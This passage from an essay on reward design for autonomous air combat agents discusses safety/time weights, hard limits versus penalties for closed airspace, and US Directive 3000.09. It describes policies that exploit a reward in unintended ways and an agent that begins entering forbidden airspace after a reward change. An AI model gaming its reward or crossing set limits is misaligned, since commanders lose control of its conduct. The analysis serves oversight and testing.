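| 0.5 | −400 | 175 s | −525 | 169 s |
| 0.8 | −485 | 170 s | −562 | 169 s |

The weight θ had the intended effect, and the effect was much stronger with MADDPG. In one example, the cautious pair lined up before entering the air defences' range and took 179 seconds, while the hasty pair went in first and took 141. But safety scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 270 to 310 for MADDPG, so changing θ shifts the average but doesn't guarantee a cautious flight.

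The policy's trade-off between time and safety also didn't quite match the weights in its reward. Going from θ = 0.5 to 0.8 gained about 11 points of time, counting both aircraft, and lost about 86 of safety. That is about eight points of safety lost for each point of time gained, when θ = 0.8 justifies losing only four. Leaving out the shaping term, the policy would have scored about 9 points better at θ = 0.8 by flying as it did at 0.5. The shaping term or variation between training runs might explain the gap. Either way, someone has to measure the trade-off the trained policy makes, because the stated weights don't guarantee it.

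The safety score measures formation and aim, which the designers expected to reduce the danger, but it does not count aircraft lost. The reward also leaves out fuel use, although the agents could choose any speed from Mach 0.4 to 1.2. Adjusting the weights cannot correct these omissions, because weights apply only to costs already in the reward.

### Limits that a win cannot buy off

No amount of reward should justify some harms. Suppose an uncrewed fighter can take three routes to its opponent, two of which may take it into airspace its commander has closed. The fighter earns 100 points for a win and loses 200 for entering the closed airspace.

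| Route | Chance of winning | Chance of entering closed airspace | Expected reward, win worth 100 | Expected reward, win worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around | 60% | 0% | 60 | 180 |
| Across a corner | 75% | 10% | 55 | 205 |
| Straight through | 90% | 60% | −30 | 150 |

When a win is worth 100 points, the policy flies around closed airspace. If the designers triple the reward for winning for an unrelated reason, such as to stop the agent from trailing its opponent without shooting, the best route cuts across the corner of that airspace, and the aircraft enters it in a tenth of its missions. The designers have unintentionally made avoiding the airspace less important relative to winning.

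A penalty weight fixes how many points the policy loses for each incursion into the airspace, so the number of incursions can change with the value of a win. If the designers instead forbid any route that can enter the airspace, the policy goes around whether a win is worth 100 points or 300, though the reward it gives up by doing so can vary.

The limit still trades wins for fewer incursions, even if nobody writes down the rate. Going around the closed airspace gives up 15 wins per 100 missions to avoid 10 incursions, or 1.5 wins for each. That may be far too many wins to give up for empty airspace, while protecting an airliner's approach path may justify giving up far more. An absolute limit also forbids good exceptions, such as entering closed airspace to avoid a collision. A literal limit of zero would even keep the aircraft on the ground if a gust or an engine failure could push it across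 the boundary on any route.

Källström and colleagues propose a framework that could include both weights and limits. It keeps the reward as a list of separate scores, and a *utility function* turns their expected totals into one number for comparing policies. That function could be a weighted sum, or it could rank every policy that breaks a limit below every policy that doesn't. As in constrained training, such a limit would hold only on average. To enforce it on every flight, engineers need something outside the policy, like the override systems on the X-62A.

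Fuel probably needs both a modest weight in the reward while there is plenty and a hard limit at the amount needed to get home. Orders to stop attacking fit a hard limit better, as do rules of engagement, which are mostly permissions and prohibitions. But the simulator has to represent the facts those rules depend on. If every training encounter is with a single enemy aircraft, the agent has no chance to learn when it shouldn't shoot.

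### Who decides what an aircraft is worth

An uncrewed aircraft's own survival is a harder case, because losing the aircraft may sometimes be right. No pilot dies, and a commander may be willing to lose a cheap aircraft to destroy an expensive one. A reward that severely penalizes every loss would give up much of the benefit of flying without a pilot.

Military buyers are moving towards aircraft they can afford to lose. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes the command as part of a push from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous systems.

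The right penalty for losing an aircraft, relative to the reward for a kill, depends on the situation. If a kill earns 100 points and losing the aircraft subtracts 25, the ratio used earlier for head-on attacks, the policy should accept any fight it has more than a 20% chance of winning. If that aircraft is the last one protecting an airfield, losing it might subtract 300 points, which raises the threshold to 75%. An engineer who fixes the penalty months earlier, perhaps just to make training stable, has made a decision that belongs to the commander.

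Designers could use a weight like θ to return the decision to the commander, by training the policy over a range of values for its own aircraft and letting the commander choose one before each mission. The commander would need to know what each setting does in practice, since the strike aircraft's policy gave up too much for speed at one end of its range. The commander could only guess how the policy would behave at settings outside the trained range.

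### US policy on unintended behaviour

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous and realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Systems must work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Before the military fields a weapon, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

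These rules suit the problem of exploits fairly well. The Department of Defense defines failure to include a system's inability to "perform as intended or designed", so a policy that earns a perfect reward in an unwanted way could still count as a failure. The directive lists coding errors and jamming as causes of failure but not a badly chosen reward, though the list is explicitly incomplete. It sets no numerical pass mark and names no test for exploits, leaving those standards to officials.

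The directive's requirement to minimise failures also covers fewer costs than the table lists. It means reducing *unintended engagements*: the use of force against people or objects that commanders didn't mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This includes attacks on friendly aircraft and many breaches of the rules of engagement. Wasted fuel, a worn-out airframe or a needlessly lost drone would have to come under the broader requirement that the system work as intended. Under the same definition, minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging a target, which would be the absurd result of taking an absolute limit to its extreme.

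The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it probably doesn't govern research flights with simulated weapons. It generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent military need. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review. It is unclear whether retraining a policy with a different reward would count as a substantial change.

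Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is often misdescribed. For example, a defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

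An update is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered one within 90 days and a review every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June and puts the deadline in early September. No new text appears to have come out by early December 2026. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. But it also aims to remove barriers to rapid deployment, so the update could strengthen or loosen the testing rules.

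Practice seems to lag behind the written policy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed almost nothing about how it applies 3000.09 to particular weapon systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any learned air combat policy has been through the review.
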